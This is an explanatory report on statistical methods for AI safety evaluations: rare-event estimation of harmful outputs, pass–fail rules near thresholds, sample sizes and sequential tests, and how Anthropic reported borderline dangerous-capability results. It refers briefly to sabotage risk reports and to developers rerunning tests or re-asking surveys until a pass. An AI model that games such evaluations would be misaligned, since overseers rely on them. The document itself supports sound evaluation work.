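Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate the rate of a rare failure without altering the model. They pause generation at intervals, copy the partial responses that seem to be heading towards the failure, and drop some of the others. Each copy carries a share of the original's probability, which keeps the estimate unbiased. They calculate that direct sampling would need around a million responses to measure a rate of 1 in 100,000 reliably.

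An unbiased estimate can still be far too low most of the time, if rare, very large overestimates balance the average. This happens in importance sampling when the altered model seldom produces some type of harmful response that the original model does produce. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this under-coverage. Its method changes the model's weights instead of its activations. The paper tested this on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling. But with 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the 95th-percentile error for such events averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16.

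Methods designed to estimate rare failures can also return an estimate of zero. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the chance that a random input makes a small model choose a particular next word. Importance sampling over inputs often found no such input and so gave an estimate of zero. A method that recombines parts of the model's internal activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the chance. They argue that overestimates may be preferable when missing a catastrophic failure is the greater danger.

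Other methods give bounds that are certain, given the judge's labels. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response, so an evaluator can search for harmful responses and add up their probabilities. The total can't exceed the true harm rate for that prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on a request for bomb ingredients, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens (words or pieces of words). Direct sampling from Llama 3.2 3B found no harmful responses, giving a Clopper–Pearson interval of 0% to 5.2% at one common setting. The search proved that the rate was at least 4 in 10 million.

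Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER* that a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. Their method also gives an upper bound, by counting all unexplored probability as potentially harmful. It explores the most likely responses first, and identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. The upper bound is probably much less useful for long, free-form answers, because the probability is spread over so many responses that most of it stays unexplored.

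All the methods for a fixed prompt need access to the model's internals or exact output probabilities, which outside evaluators often lack. They also don't measure how the model responds to other prompts. When Angell and colleagues reworded harmful requests without trying to make them more effective, the estimated harm rates often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4, a small open-weight model, rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

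In one study, estimates from 30% of 7,725 reworded requests predicted the worst rates among the other 70% well. But the requests were rewordings of only 309 originals and were split at random, so nearly every original probably had rewordings in both groups. The result is therefore little evidence of how well such estimates would work for new kinds of requests.

An evaluator who wants to generalise beyond the tested prompts still has to sample prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues draw prompts at random, compute bounds for them, and then put an ordinary confidence interval on the share that are risky. Even an evaluator who knew the exact harm rate for every prompt tested would need 299 independent prompts, all safe, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of prompts are risky.

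## Decision rules for results close to the limit

The model in the running example had 18 successes in 400 prompts, which fits true rates on both sides of the 5% limit. Whether it passes depends on a rule that someone has to choose. There are three simple candidates:

- Direct comparison: the model passes if its measured rate is at most 5%, which allows 20 successes.
- The strict rule: the model passes if the one-sided 95% upper bound on its rate is at most 5%, which allows 12 successes.
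- The lenient rule: the model fails only if the one-sided 95% lower bound is above 5%, which allows 27 successes.

The table gives each rule's chance of a wrong verdict, from the exact binomial distribution.

| True rate | Correct verdict | Direct comparison | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Pass | under 0.1% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 3% | Pass | 1% | 42% | under 0.1% |
| 4% | Pass | 13% | 81% | 0.3% |
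| 5% | Pass | 44% | 96% | 5% |
| 6% | Fail | 23% | 0.4% | 77% |
| 7% | Fail | 7% | under 0.1% | 47% |
| 8% | Fail | 1% | under 0.1% | 21% |

With 18 successes, the model passes under direct comparison and the lenient rule but fails under the strict rule.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compared the same three rules in simulated model updates. An update was harmful if its average score in any category of tasks fell more than 0.02 below the old model's. They made one category fall by 0.022, which exceeded the limit by about a quarter of a standard error with 512 examples per category. Direct comparison released the harmful update in about 41% of trials and the strict rule in under 3%. The lenient rule released it in 93% of trials with one category and 99.7% with 32, because their version of the rule required stronger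 evidence of harm in each category as the number of categories grew.

### The burden of proof

The null hypothesis is the claim that stands unless the data contradict it. Under the strict rule, the null hypothesis is that the model's true rate is above the limit, so the developer has to show that the model is safe enough. The lenient rule uses the opposite null hypothesis, so anyone who objects to the model has to show that its true rate is above the limit.

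This choice matters most when the test is small. With only 40 prompts, no model can pass the strict rule, because even a model with a true rate of exactly 5% has no successes in 13% of such tests. Under the lenient rule, a model with a true rate of 10% passes 63% of the time with 40 prompts but only 1.5% of the time with 400. A developer who wants a pass therefore has a reason to run a large test under the strict rule and a small one under the lenient rule.

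That incentive is a good argument for the strict rule, since the developer usually decides how much testing to do. A second argument is that a wrong pass may do far more harm than a wrong fail. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) makes this argument about uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's ability to cause harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on practice among AI companies, similarly notes that missing a harmful capability is worse than running extra tests.

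The lenient rule makes more sense when a fail has serious consequences of its own. A regulator who wants to fine a developer or withdraw a widely used model should arguably have to show that the model exceeds the limit. The rule also suits routine monitoring of a model that has already passed a demanding test, where a strict rule would raise many false alarms. Direct comparison is reasonable if both errors are equally bad and the decision cannot wait.

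A rough calculation connects these rules to the costs of error. Suppose a wrong pass costs C_p and a wrong fail costs C_f, however far the true rate is from the limit. Passing the model then has the lower expected cost if

P(rate above the limit) < C_f/(C_f + C_p).

If all rates were equally plausible before the test, as assumed earlier, 18 successes leave a 37% probability that the rate is above 5%. Passing the model is then justified only if a wrong pass is less than 1.7 times as bad as a wrong fail. The strict rule's maximum of 12 successes is right for someone who considers a wrong pass about 16 to 28 times as bad as a wrong fail.

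### Sample size and the gap to the limit

The strict rule will often fail a good model unless the test is large enough. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the true rate is p₁. For the strict rule, power is the probability that a model passes when its true rate, p₁, is below the limit.

In the normal approximation, the model passes if its measured rate is at most

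τ − z_α √(τ(1 − τ)/n),

where z_α is 1.645 for a 5% risk of wrongly passing a model at the limit. For a power of 1 − β, this cut-off must be at least z_β standard errors above p₁, where z_β is 0.842 for 80% power. Solving for n gives

n = [(z_α √(τ(1 − τ)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁)))/(τ − p₁)]².

The squared gap in the denominator again means that half the gap takes about four times as many prompts. These are the approximate sizes for a 5% limit:

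| True rate | Prompts for 80% power | Prompts for 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 250 | 390 |
| 3% | 630 | 1,020 |
| 4% | 2,740 | 4,640 |
| 4.5% | 11,360 | 19,570 |
| 4.9% | 292,000 | 509,000 |

With 400 prompts, a model has an 80% chance of passing only if its true rate is about 2.5%, half the limit. For a model close to the limit, lowering the true rate may well take less work than proving it is already low enough.

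Under the lenient rule, high power protects against wrong passes instead. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. If that effect were a true rate of 8%, the developer would need about 720 prompts to reach 95% power. With 400 prompts, the rule would detect such a model only 79% of the time.

The inverse-square relationship also holds for methods that assume less about the data. Zhang, Wu and Qian give a sample-size formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any scores within a known range. For one pass-fail rate with a gap of one percentage point, the formula gives about 45,000 prompts for 80% power, compared with 2,740 above. Most of the difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality does not account for the low variance of a rate near 5%.

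### Concluding that a capability is absent

The same reasoning applies to rule-out evaluations, which aim to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026) treat this as a one-sided test of whether the true success rate is below a threshold p₀, given k successes in n independent trials. They derive exact tests and power curves for finite samples, which don't depend on a normal approximation. An exact test of this type computes the probability of k or fewer successes if the true rate is p₀. For 18 successes in 400 trials and a threshold of 5%, that probability is 38%, far above the usual 5% significance level.

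Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones that had reported a capability as absent were too small to rule it out at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The models may still have lacked the capability.

They also propose a sequential test, which can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. The test is a version of Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which compares how likely the results are under two rates. For rates of 3% and 5%, with a 5% risk of passing the worse model and a 20% risk of failing the better one, it works like this:

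1. After each response, divide the probability of all the results so far at a true rate of 3% by their probability at 5%.
2. Pass the model if this ratio reaches 16.
3. Fail the model if the ratio falls to 0.21.
4. Otherwise, test another prompt.

Each successful attack counts against the model about as much as 25 failed attacks count in its favour. The model can pass after 134 prompts at the earliest, if no attack succeeds. By Wald's approximation, the sequential test needs about 390 prompts on average if the true attack success rate is 3%, and about 230 if it is 5%. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs 630, so the sequential test uses 38% fewer prompts on average at a true rate of 3%.

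If the test had not already stopped, 18 successes in 400 prompts would not be enough to pass or fail the model. Another success within the next 10 prompts would fail it, while 193 more prompts without a success would pass it. A single run can take more than 630 prompts, so the developer also needs to set a maximum in advance.

A simpler way to save prompts is to stop a fixed test once its verdict is certain. Under the strict rule, a fail is certain at the 13th success, which a model with a true rate of 6% reaches after about 217 prompts on average. *Early Detection of Treatments Side Effect* (2024) proves that stopping this way leaves the power unchanged in tests that count side effects in vaccinated people. Stopping early saves few prompts for good models, because a pass isn't certain until nearly all the prompts are done. If the test stops when the 13th success comes at prompt n, 13/n is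 too high on average, and the unbiased estimate of the rate is 12/(n − 1).

### Safety margins

The strict rule contains a margin for sampling error, since it requires a measured rate of 3.0% or less to meet a 5% limit. This margin shrinks as the number of prompts grows. A developer may also want a margin for problems that more prompts can't solve, such as a lenient judge or attackers who improve after release. That margin should stay the same size however large the test is.

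The two margins serve different purposes, so a developer may need both. If the developer sets an internal limit of 4% to allow for better attacks after release, and requires the upper confidence bound to be below it, the maximum number of successes in 400 falls from 12 to 9.

A safety margin requires a measurable limit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the published safety policies of twelve AI companies and argued that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could emerge unexpectedly. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions.

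### A third outcome

An evaluator who doesn't have to choose between pass and fail can combine the strict and lenient rules. *AgentAssay* (2026), a testing method for AI agents, gives a pass if the whole confidence interval meets the threshold, a fail if the whole interval misses it, and an inconclusive verdict otherwise. In one example, an agent had to succeed at least 85% of the time. After 50 trials, the lower end of its interval was 78.9%, so the result was inconclusive.

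In the running example, the model would pass with at most 12 successes, fail with at least 28, and remain unresolved in between. The result would be unresolved 92% of the time for a model exactly at the limit and 42% of the time for one with a true success rate of 3%.

The developer must decide beforehand what happens after an unresolved result, because this determines who has the burden of proof. Releasing unresolved models anyway is equivalent to using the lenient rule, while holding them back is equivalent to using the strict rule with a more informative label.

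It is often better to gather more evidence. The Frontier Model Forum describes a practice in which a model's closeness to a threshold prompts a deeper assessment. Some developers also specify in advance how large an improvement over an earlier model will trigger one. If the developer plans a second test with fresh prompts, it has to divide the allowed risk of a wrong pass between the two tests. Allowing 2.5% for each lowers the maximum number of successes in the first test from 12 to 11.

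Developers can also report the strictest limit that the data show the model meets. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of whether language models can report on their own computation, does something similar when testing whether an effect is negligible. It reports the smallest margin that the effect can be shown to fall within, so readers don't have to accept a margin that the researchers chose. For 18 successes in 400, the strictest limit is the upper bound of 6.6%. By the strict rule, the model would meet a 7% limit but hasn't met a 5% one.

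### The EU's Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but they may use other methods (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission due a year later.

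Developers who sign the code agree to apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and to describe it in a report to the EU's AI Office. The margin must be appropriate for the risk and allow for uncertainties such as improvements in capability after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and safeguards that users circumvent. A larger sample wouldn't solve most of these problems.

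The code deals with sampling error separately. Evaluations must have "internal validity", which developers can show by, for example, using large enough samples and measuring statistical significance and power. These provisions set no significance level, minimum power or size of margin. They put the general burden on the developer, who may release a model only after determining that its risks are acceptable. But a developer could use either the strict rule or direct comparison with a margin to determine this, and the two might give different verdicts on 18 successes in 400.

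Under a related provision, a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed is exempt from some requirements, including independent external evaluation. Among other conditions, its scores on relevant capability benchmarks must be no higher than the earlier model's, "within a negligible margin of error". A test that finds no significant difference is not enough to show this. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that such a result is equally consistent with a test that was too small. It is better to choose the largest acceptable difference beforehand and check that the confidence interval excludes anything worse. The code partly addresses this by requiring a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error, but again gives no number.

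### Repeated looks and reruns

A fixed-sample test is valid for one look at the data. If an evaluator checks the result after every batch and stops at the first pass, each check adds another chance of a false pass. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated this with rankings of six equally good models. With a single planned look, two standard methods wrongly found a difference in 3.3% and 3.6% of runs. With 200 looks, the error rate of fixed-sample methods rose to between 30% and 51%, compared with 1.6% for a method designed for continuous checking.

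Such methods are called anytime-valid because their guarantee holds no matter when the evaluator stops. *CELEUS* (2026) builds anytime-valid intervals for language model tests, and *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) uses the same approach to limit how often an AI system releases an answer to a problem it can't reliably solve.

The flexibility can require many samples. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) stops sampling when an interval meant to cover all sample sizes at once lies entirely above or below the limit. After 400 responses, its 95% interval extends 8.6 percentage points on either side of the measured rate. Even with no successes, it would take 1,222 prompts to show that a model meets a 5% limit. Much of this requirement comes from using Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the low variance of rare outcomes. Wald's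 test needs far fewer samples at low rates because it uses the exact probabilities.

Rerunning a whole test until the model passes creates the same problem. Suppose a model is exactly at its limit and has a one-half chance of passing each time. The chance that it passes at least one of three independent tests is

1 − (1/2)³ = 87.5%.

If the developer tests a model repeatedly and reports only the pass, readers will mistake a nearly certain outcome for evidence of safety. Getting a pass takes more attempts under the strict rule, but a model at exactly 5% still has a 51% chance of passing at least one of 20 tests.

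A developer can allow three attempts by dividing the 5% risk among them, which lowers the maximum number of successes in each 400-prompt attempt from 12 to 10. A model with a true rate of 3% then has a 72% chance of passing at least once. Pooling all 1,200 prompts in one test is much better, because the maximum is then 47 successes and the same model has a 97% chance of passing.

A developer can legitimately retest a model after improving it, but the new test needs new prompts. Zhang, Wu and Qian recommend returning to the old model after a failed test and treating any repaired version as a new attempt, with fresh data or a sequential plan fixed in advance. They simulated what happens when developers instead search many candidates using the same test data. With 100 slightly harmful candidates, at least one passed an uncorrected test in 97.5% of trials, compared with 3.0% when each candidate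 had to pass at one hundredth of the usual error level. A developer can keep the usual error level for each candidate by fixing their order beforehand and stopping at the first failure.

These decision rules don't help if nobody knows how many tests a developer ran. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that government AI safety institutes host a secure register where researchers record their plans before collecting data.

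### Limits that are themselves estimates

Some limits come from measurements. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may use the performance of human experts as a threshold for ruling out risk, on the assumption that the danger becomes serious only near expert level. If τ̂ is the measured limit, the variance of the distance between the model and the limit is

Var(θ̂ − τ̂) = Var(θ̂) + Var(τ̂) − 2Cov(θ̂, τ̂).

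Suppose 20 experts average 60% on a virology test, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between experts, and a model scores 53% on 200 questions. The standard error is 3.4 points for the expert average and 3.5 for the model. If the developer treats the 60% limit as exact, the model is 2.0 standard errors below it and passes the strict rule. If the two errors are independent, the combined standard error is 4.9 points, so the model is only 1.4 standard errors below the limit and doesn't pass. Adding questions would make the model's score more precise, but about half of the uncertainty comes from the expert average, and the developer would need more experts to reduce it.

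When a developer compares two models on the same prompts, the covariance term can reduce the standard error of the difference. If two models have success rates of 4.5% and 4.0% on separate sets of 400 prompts, the difference has a standard error of 1.4 points. If they share the same 400 prompts and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 1.0 points.

A limit can also be a multiple r of a reference rate, such as the factor of 1.5 in MLCommons' grades. For independent samples, the logarithm of the measured ratio has approximate variance

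(1 − p)/(np) + (1 − p_R)/(n_R p_R),

where p_R and n_R are the reference system's rate and number of prompts. With 18 successes in 400 for the model and 16 in 400 for the reference, the ratio is 1.1, but the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 2.2. That is far too wide to show that the true ratio is below 1.5.

Ratios are especially unstable when the control group has few successes. Suppose 6 of 50 novices complete a dangerous task with a model's help and 2 of 50 complete it without. The estimated uplift is a factor of 3, with an approximate interval from 0.6 to 14. If nobody in the control group had succeeded, the ratio would be undefined.

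An evaluator can avoid dividing by a small number by testing whether p − r·p_R is below zero. Its estimate has variance

p(1 − p)/n + r² p_R(1 − p_R)/n_R.

The factor r² gives errors in the reference rate more weight. With r = 1.5 and the rates above, the reference system contributes about twice as much variance as the model. A developer with a fixed total number of prompts should therefore give the reference system more of them, in this case about 1.4 times as many as the model.

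### Combining several limits

A model often has to meet several limits, such as one for each category of harm. If it passes only when every category meets the strict rule, each test can use the full 5% error level, for the same reason that the separate upper bounds for several attacks didn't need widening. Zhang, Wu and Qian use this approach, called an intersection–union test, which is valid even if results in different categories are correlated.

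Requiring a model to pass every category lowers power. With 400 prompts per category, a model with a true rate of 2% in each has a 94% chance of passing a single category but only a 53% chance of passing ten independent ones. For an 80% chance of passing all ten with a true rate of 3% in each, the developer needs about 1,230 prompts per category, compared with 630 if there is only one category.

Rules that require only one significant result out of several need a correction. Suppose the developer applies the lenient rule to ten categories and fails the model if any of them is significantly above 5%. A model exactly at every limit would then fail 39% of the time. *Optimal Sequential Procedure for Early Detection of Multiple Side Effects* (2024) corrects for this in a test for two side effects by giving each half the total error level. For ten categories, testing each at 0.5% raises the number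 of successes needed for a fail from 28 to 33, but it also lowers the chance of detecting a true rate of 8% in one category from 79% to 45%. For this reason, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns against strict corrections in safety studies and recommends reporting both corrected and uncorrected results.

The opposite problem arises when one missing skill is enough for a pass. The Frontier Model Forum describes "bottleneck" assessments, in which a developer can argue that the risk is low because the model lacks a skill needed to cause severe harm. If the developer tests four skills separately and passes the model when any one appears absent, each test adds another chance of passing it wrongly. Under the strict rule, which allows at most 12 successes in 400, a model exactly at the threshold for all four skills would pass about 13% of the time.

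Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide two corrections for testing m capabilities. Bonferroni's method compares each p-value with α/m. Simes's method rejects the hypothesis that all the capabilities are present if, for any j, the jth smallest p-value is at most jα/m. It rejects at least as often as Bonferroni's method, but it requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a suitable way. A rejection by Simes's method shows that at least one capability is absent but doesn't identify which.

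## How frontier developers report results near their thresholds

With each release, companies that train the most capable AI models usually publish a system card, a long document that describes the model and its test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 is useful for studying thresholds because Anthropic set numerical limits in advance and several results were very close to them.

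Most of the tests were rule-out evaluations. If a model scores above the limit, the test can no longer rule out the dangerous capability, but the score doesn't show that the model has it. Anthropic was mainly concerned with two capabilities. AI R&D-4 is the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. CBRN-4 is the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state programme for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

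| Test | Preset limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Virology trial: average score relative to a control group | above 2× | 1.97× |
| Virology trial: average critical failures, out of 18 | below 4.5 | 5.8 |
| AI research tasks: weighted average score | 0.6 | 0.604 |
| Hard coding problems solved, out of 45 | above 50% | 21 (46.7%) |
| Text-based reinforcement learning task | above 0.9 | best 0.975, mean below 0.9 |

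Anthropic's written results give no standard error or interval for any of these figures. Readers can still estimate how precise each test would have to be for its verdict to be informative.

### The virology trial

In the trial, experts with PhDs had to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, with help from either Claude or the internet alone. Anthropic registered two warning signs beforehand: the Claude group averaging more than double the control group's score, or averaging fewer than 4.5 critical failures.

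The experts who used Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.668, 1.97 times the control group's score, so the control group must have averaged about 0.339. If it had averaged 0.334, the ratio would have been exactly 2.

The written results don't give the number of participants, so a reader can't calculate a standard error. Suppose there were ten people in each group and individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15. The usual approximation for ratios would then give a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 2.7. The strict rule requires the one-sided 95% upper bound to be below 2. To meet it with an observed ratio of 1.97, the trial would need about 2,900 people in each group. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that the model roughly doubled scores, but almost no evidence about whether the true ratio is above or below 2.

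The critical failures give a slightly clearer result. Fewer failures indicate a more capable model, so 5.8 is 1.3 failures on the safe side of the limit. With ten participants and a standard deviation of 3, the standard error would be 0.95 and the result would be 1.4 standard errors from the limit, still less than the 1.645 that the strict rule requires.

Whether a model exceeds a limit on a ratio also depends heavily on the control group's score. Participants had four days in this trial but only two in the earlier trial of Claude Opus 4, so Anthropic sensibly compared each model with its own control group. The ratio rose only from 1.82 to 1.97 between the two trials, while the absolute gain over the control group rose from about 0.22 to 0.33. If the highest possible score is 1 and the control group averages more than 0.5, the result cannot exceed the 2× limit, however much the model helps.

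### The research and coding tests

The score of 0.604 comes from a set of tasks that test whether the model can do machine-learning and alignment research on its own. Anthropic chose 0.6 as a conservative limit. A lower score would rule out AI R&D-4 with confidence, and a higher one would call for closer scrutiny.

The number of tasks isn't given here either. With 20 equally weighted tasks and a standard deviation of 0.3 between task scores, the standard error would be 0.067, so 0.604 would be only 0.06 standard errors above the limit. A score of 0.596 would have ruled out the capability under Anthropic's rule, even though the evidence would have been practically the same. The strict rule would require a score of about 0.49 or less.

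The coding problems come from SWE-bench Verified, a public test in which models fix real software bugs. Anthropic used the 45 problems that would take an engineer more than an hour, and set the limit at an average pass rate above 50% over ten runs. The limit relates to the ability to complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, which is a lower capability than AI R&D-4.

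If the 45 problems are a sample from a larger set of similar problems, the 95% Wilson interval for 21 successes runs from about 33% to 61%. If they are the whole population of interest, the only uncertainty is run-to-run noise, which depends on how consistently the model solves each problem. The table assumes that the model always solves 16 problems, solves 10 half the time and never solves the other 19. It gives results for one run and for ten because the reported 21 could be a single-run count or a rounded ten-run average.

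| The 45 problems are | Runs | Standard error (points) | Standard errors below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sample | 1 | 7.4 | 0.4 |
| A sample | 10 | 6.6 | 0.5 |
| The whole population | 1 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| The whole population | 10 | 1.1 | 3.0 |

The same score could therefore be clearly below the limit or too close to call. The limit is meant to indicate general ability at software tasks, so it makes more sense to treat the problems as a sample, though they all come from Python projects and were not chosen at random. The verdict had little practical effect because Anthropic was already applying the security standard it aimed to have in place by the time a model reached this capability.

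### Best scores and average scores

In the reinforcement learning task, the model had to write software that helps a weaker model perform better. The model's best score exceeded the limit of 0.9, but its mean score did not. Anthropic counted this as crossing the threshold, although the limit was stated without specifying which score it applies to.

The best and mean scores estimate different quantities, as do the any-of-N and single-attempt success rates. The best score is the more cautious choice for ruling out a capability, but it tends to rise with the number of runs, so a limit on it requires a fixed number of runs.

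Anthropic's practice varied from test to test. For a task about training a small language model, it applied the limit to the average score. A forecasting task was another case where a best result crossed narrowly, with the model's lowest error at 5.66 and the human baseline at 5.8. For automated tests of weapons-related capabilities, Anthropic reported the highest score from several versions of the model, including some without safety training. This makes Anthropic less likely to rule out a capability by mistake.

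### How staff surveys carried the decision

Claude Opus 4.5 roughly reached the preset limits on Anthropic's automated tests for AI R&D-4, so the tests could no longer rule out that capability. Anthropic therefore also relied on its staff's impressions of the model and on a survey of 18 technical employees, most of them among the company's 30 heaviest users of its coding tool, Claude Code. Each respondent spent more than two hours testing the model on their own work. Anthropic would count the survey towards ruling out AI R&D-4 if fewer than half of the respondents thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher and their median estimate of its productivity boost was below 3×.

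None of the 18 respondents thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher, and the median improvement was 100%, or 2×. If the 18 were a random sample of heavy users, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the share who thought it could would be about 15%, far below half, so sampling error is not the main problem here.

The limits are harder to defend. If a quarter of the heaviest users thought a model could do a junior researcher's job, that would be a serious warning, but the survey would still count towards ruling out the capability. The choice of the median also mattered, because the mean improvement was 220%, or 3.2×, which would have exceeded a 3× limit on the mean.

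Self-reported productivity is also unreliable. On the forum LessWrong, the user wunan didn't believe such figures, citing research by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in which people overestimated how much AI helped them. If the staff did the same, the survey measured the boost poorly, though the true boost was even further below the limit.

After an internal review, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision that the model had neither capability. Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out capabilities confidently, and that the case for ruling out CBRN-4 was less clear than it would have liked. An outside biosecurity expert had found that, unlike earlier models, this one could produce some credible ideas for enhanced biological threats.

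Anthropic relied mainly on a similar survey for its next large model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several problems with the survey. The most important question, put to 16 employees, was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so all 16 could have given that answer while believing the chance was 40%.

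Anthropic reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold, but only after contacting five employees who had initially answered differently. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but warned that people might feel pushed towards lower-risk answers in a conversation. Following up only the worrying answers, like rerunning only the failed tests, can correct mistakes in just one direction.

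METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated dangerous research. It recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%.

### Missing and unlabelled error bars

*Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025) criticises AI companies for publishing single numbers without intervals, even in tests for extreme risks. Gelman, a statistician, suggests repeating a run from different starting points to get a rough lower bound on the uncertainty. A fuller estimate would require a model of how the data were collected, or an approximation to one, such as the bootstrap.

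Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, replied that the company measures error bars internally. He said it leaves them out of publications because of convention, laziness and the need to write for a worldwide audience. He also pointed out that the sample size is hard to define when a test has three topics, 150 questions, ten answers per question and one trained model.

The right error bar depends on whether the score is meant to cover only these questions, similar new ones or new topics. Three topics are too few to conclude much about new ones, and testing one trained model can't show how a retrained one would differ. An error bar is still worth including, with a label specifying what it covers.

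In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo writes that when developers do publish error bars, the bars usually extend one standard error on either side. Such bars contain the true value only about 68% of the time, but readers tend to treat them as nearly certain to contain it. Arawjo recommends 95% intervals and says the only report he had found that used them was METR's, on the length of tasks that models can complete.

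In the running example, suppose 16 of the 400 attacks had succeeded. The measured rate would be 4.0%, and an error bar of one standard error would run from 3.0% to just under 5%, so the model would appear to be below the 5% limit. But a model with a true rate of exactly 5% would do at least this well about 21% of the time. The 95% textbook interval shows this uncertainty more clearly because it runs from 2.1% to 5.9%, which includes the limit.

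Besides omitting the confidence level, error bar labels can leave unclear which sources of variation the bars include. Arawjo notes that Anthropic described some error bars only as bootstrap sampling "within problems". If this means that the runs were resampled while the problems stayed fixed, the bars leave out the variation between problems. In the coding example with ten runs, they would reflect a standard error of 1.1 points, while the standard error for estimating performance on similar problems is 6.6 points.

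Even a correctly labelled interval can mislead people who treat its ends as sharp boundaries. Arawjo suggests drawing the 95% interval as a solid bar that fades out towards the ends of the 99% and 99.9% intervals. If the chart also marked the limit, readers could see whether a result was barely or comfortably clear of it.

Error margins are optional in industry guidance. The Frontier Model Forum says that assessment results "may include" them, even though it acknowledges that benchmark results become a less reliable guide to real-world risk as models approach a threshold.

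### The case for conservative limits

Anthropic mainly defends its limits by saying they are much lower than the point at which a model would become dangerous. It calls the limits in the virology trial "highly conservative", because a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol. Most protocols from a group that averaged 4.5 failures would therefore still be unusable. Written protocols may also be a poor guide to what people could do in a laboratory.

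On this view, the purpose of a limit is to prompt scrutiny. A false alarm creates some extra work, and a missed alarm does little harm if the real danger is still far away. So it would hardly matter whether the true uplift was 1.97 or 2.03.

This is a good argument against treating every narrow crossing as a crisis, but it requires some idea of how far the limit is from the danger. Anthropic admits it has a limited understanding of the state weapons programmes that CBRN-4 concerns, so the distance for that threshold is largely a matter of judgment. The argument also requires the closer scrutiny to be informative. The score on the research tasks was just above its limit and the score in the virology trial was just below, but Anthropic reached the same conclusion about both capabilities. For AI R&D-4, that conclusion depended heavily on a survey that provided weak assurance.

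Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, doubts that developers will apply their thresholds literally. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he expects a developer to revise or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act as if a clearly risky model had crossed one even if it technically hadn't. He would prefer developers to honour their thresholds even when a crossing seems not to count.

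### Applying safeguards without a clear verdict

In the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Its policy required two measures for AI R&D-4: such a report and a security standard that Anthropic already applied. The company could then comply with the policy without deciding whether a borderline model had crossed the threshold.

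Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model released in February, reports that the model crossed most of the rule-out limits for AI R&D-4. Anthropic didn't believe that the model fully had the capability, but it applied the security standard anyway. It had already published a full sabotage analysis for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6, and it added a short assessment for Sonnet 4.6.

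In effect, this holds unresolved models to the stricter requirements. The developer may pay for safeguards it doesn't need, but a few points of noise no longer determine whether the safeguards are in place. This works only if the developer knows which safeguards to apply and can afford them. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic said it had not yet worked out detailed commitments for the next threshold, at which AI would dramatically speed up AI progress.

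### A twofold limit on the pace of AI research

According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report set the threshold for the company's own rate of progress at double the pace before AI began to speed it up. Anthropic judged that it had not reached this threshold, but was less confident about that than before.

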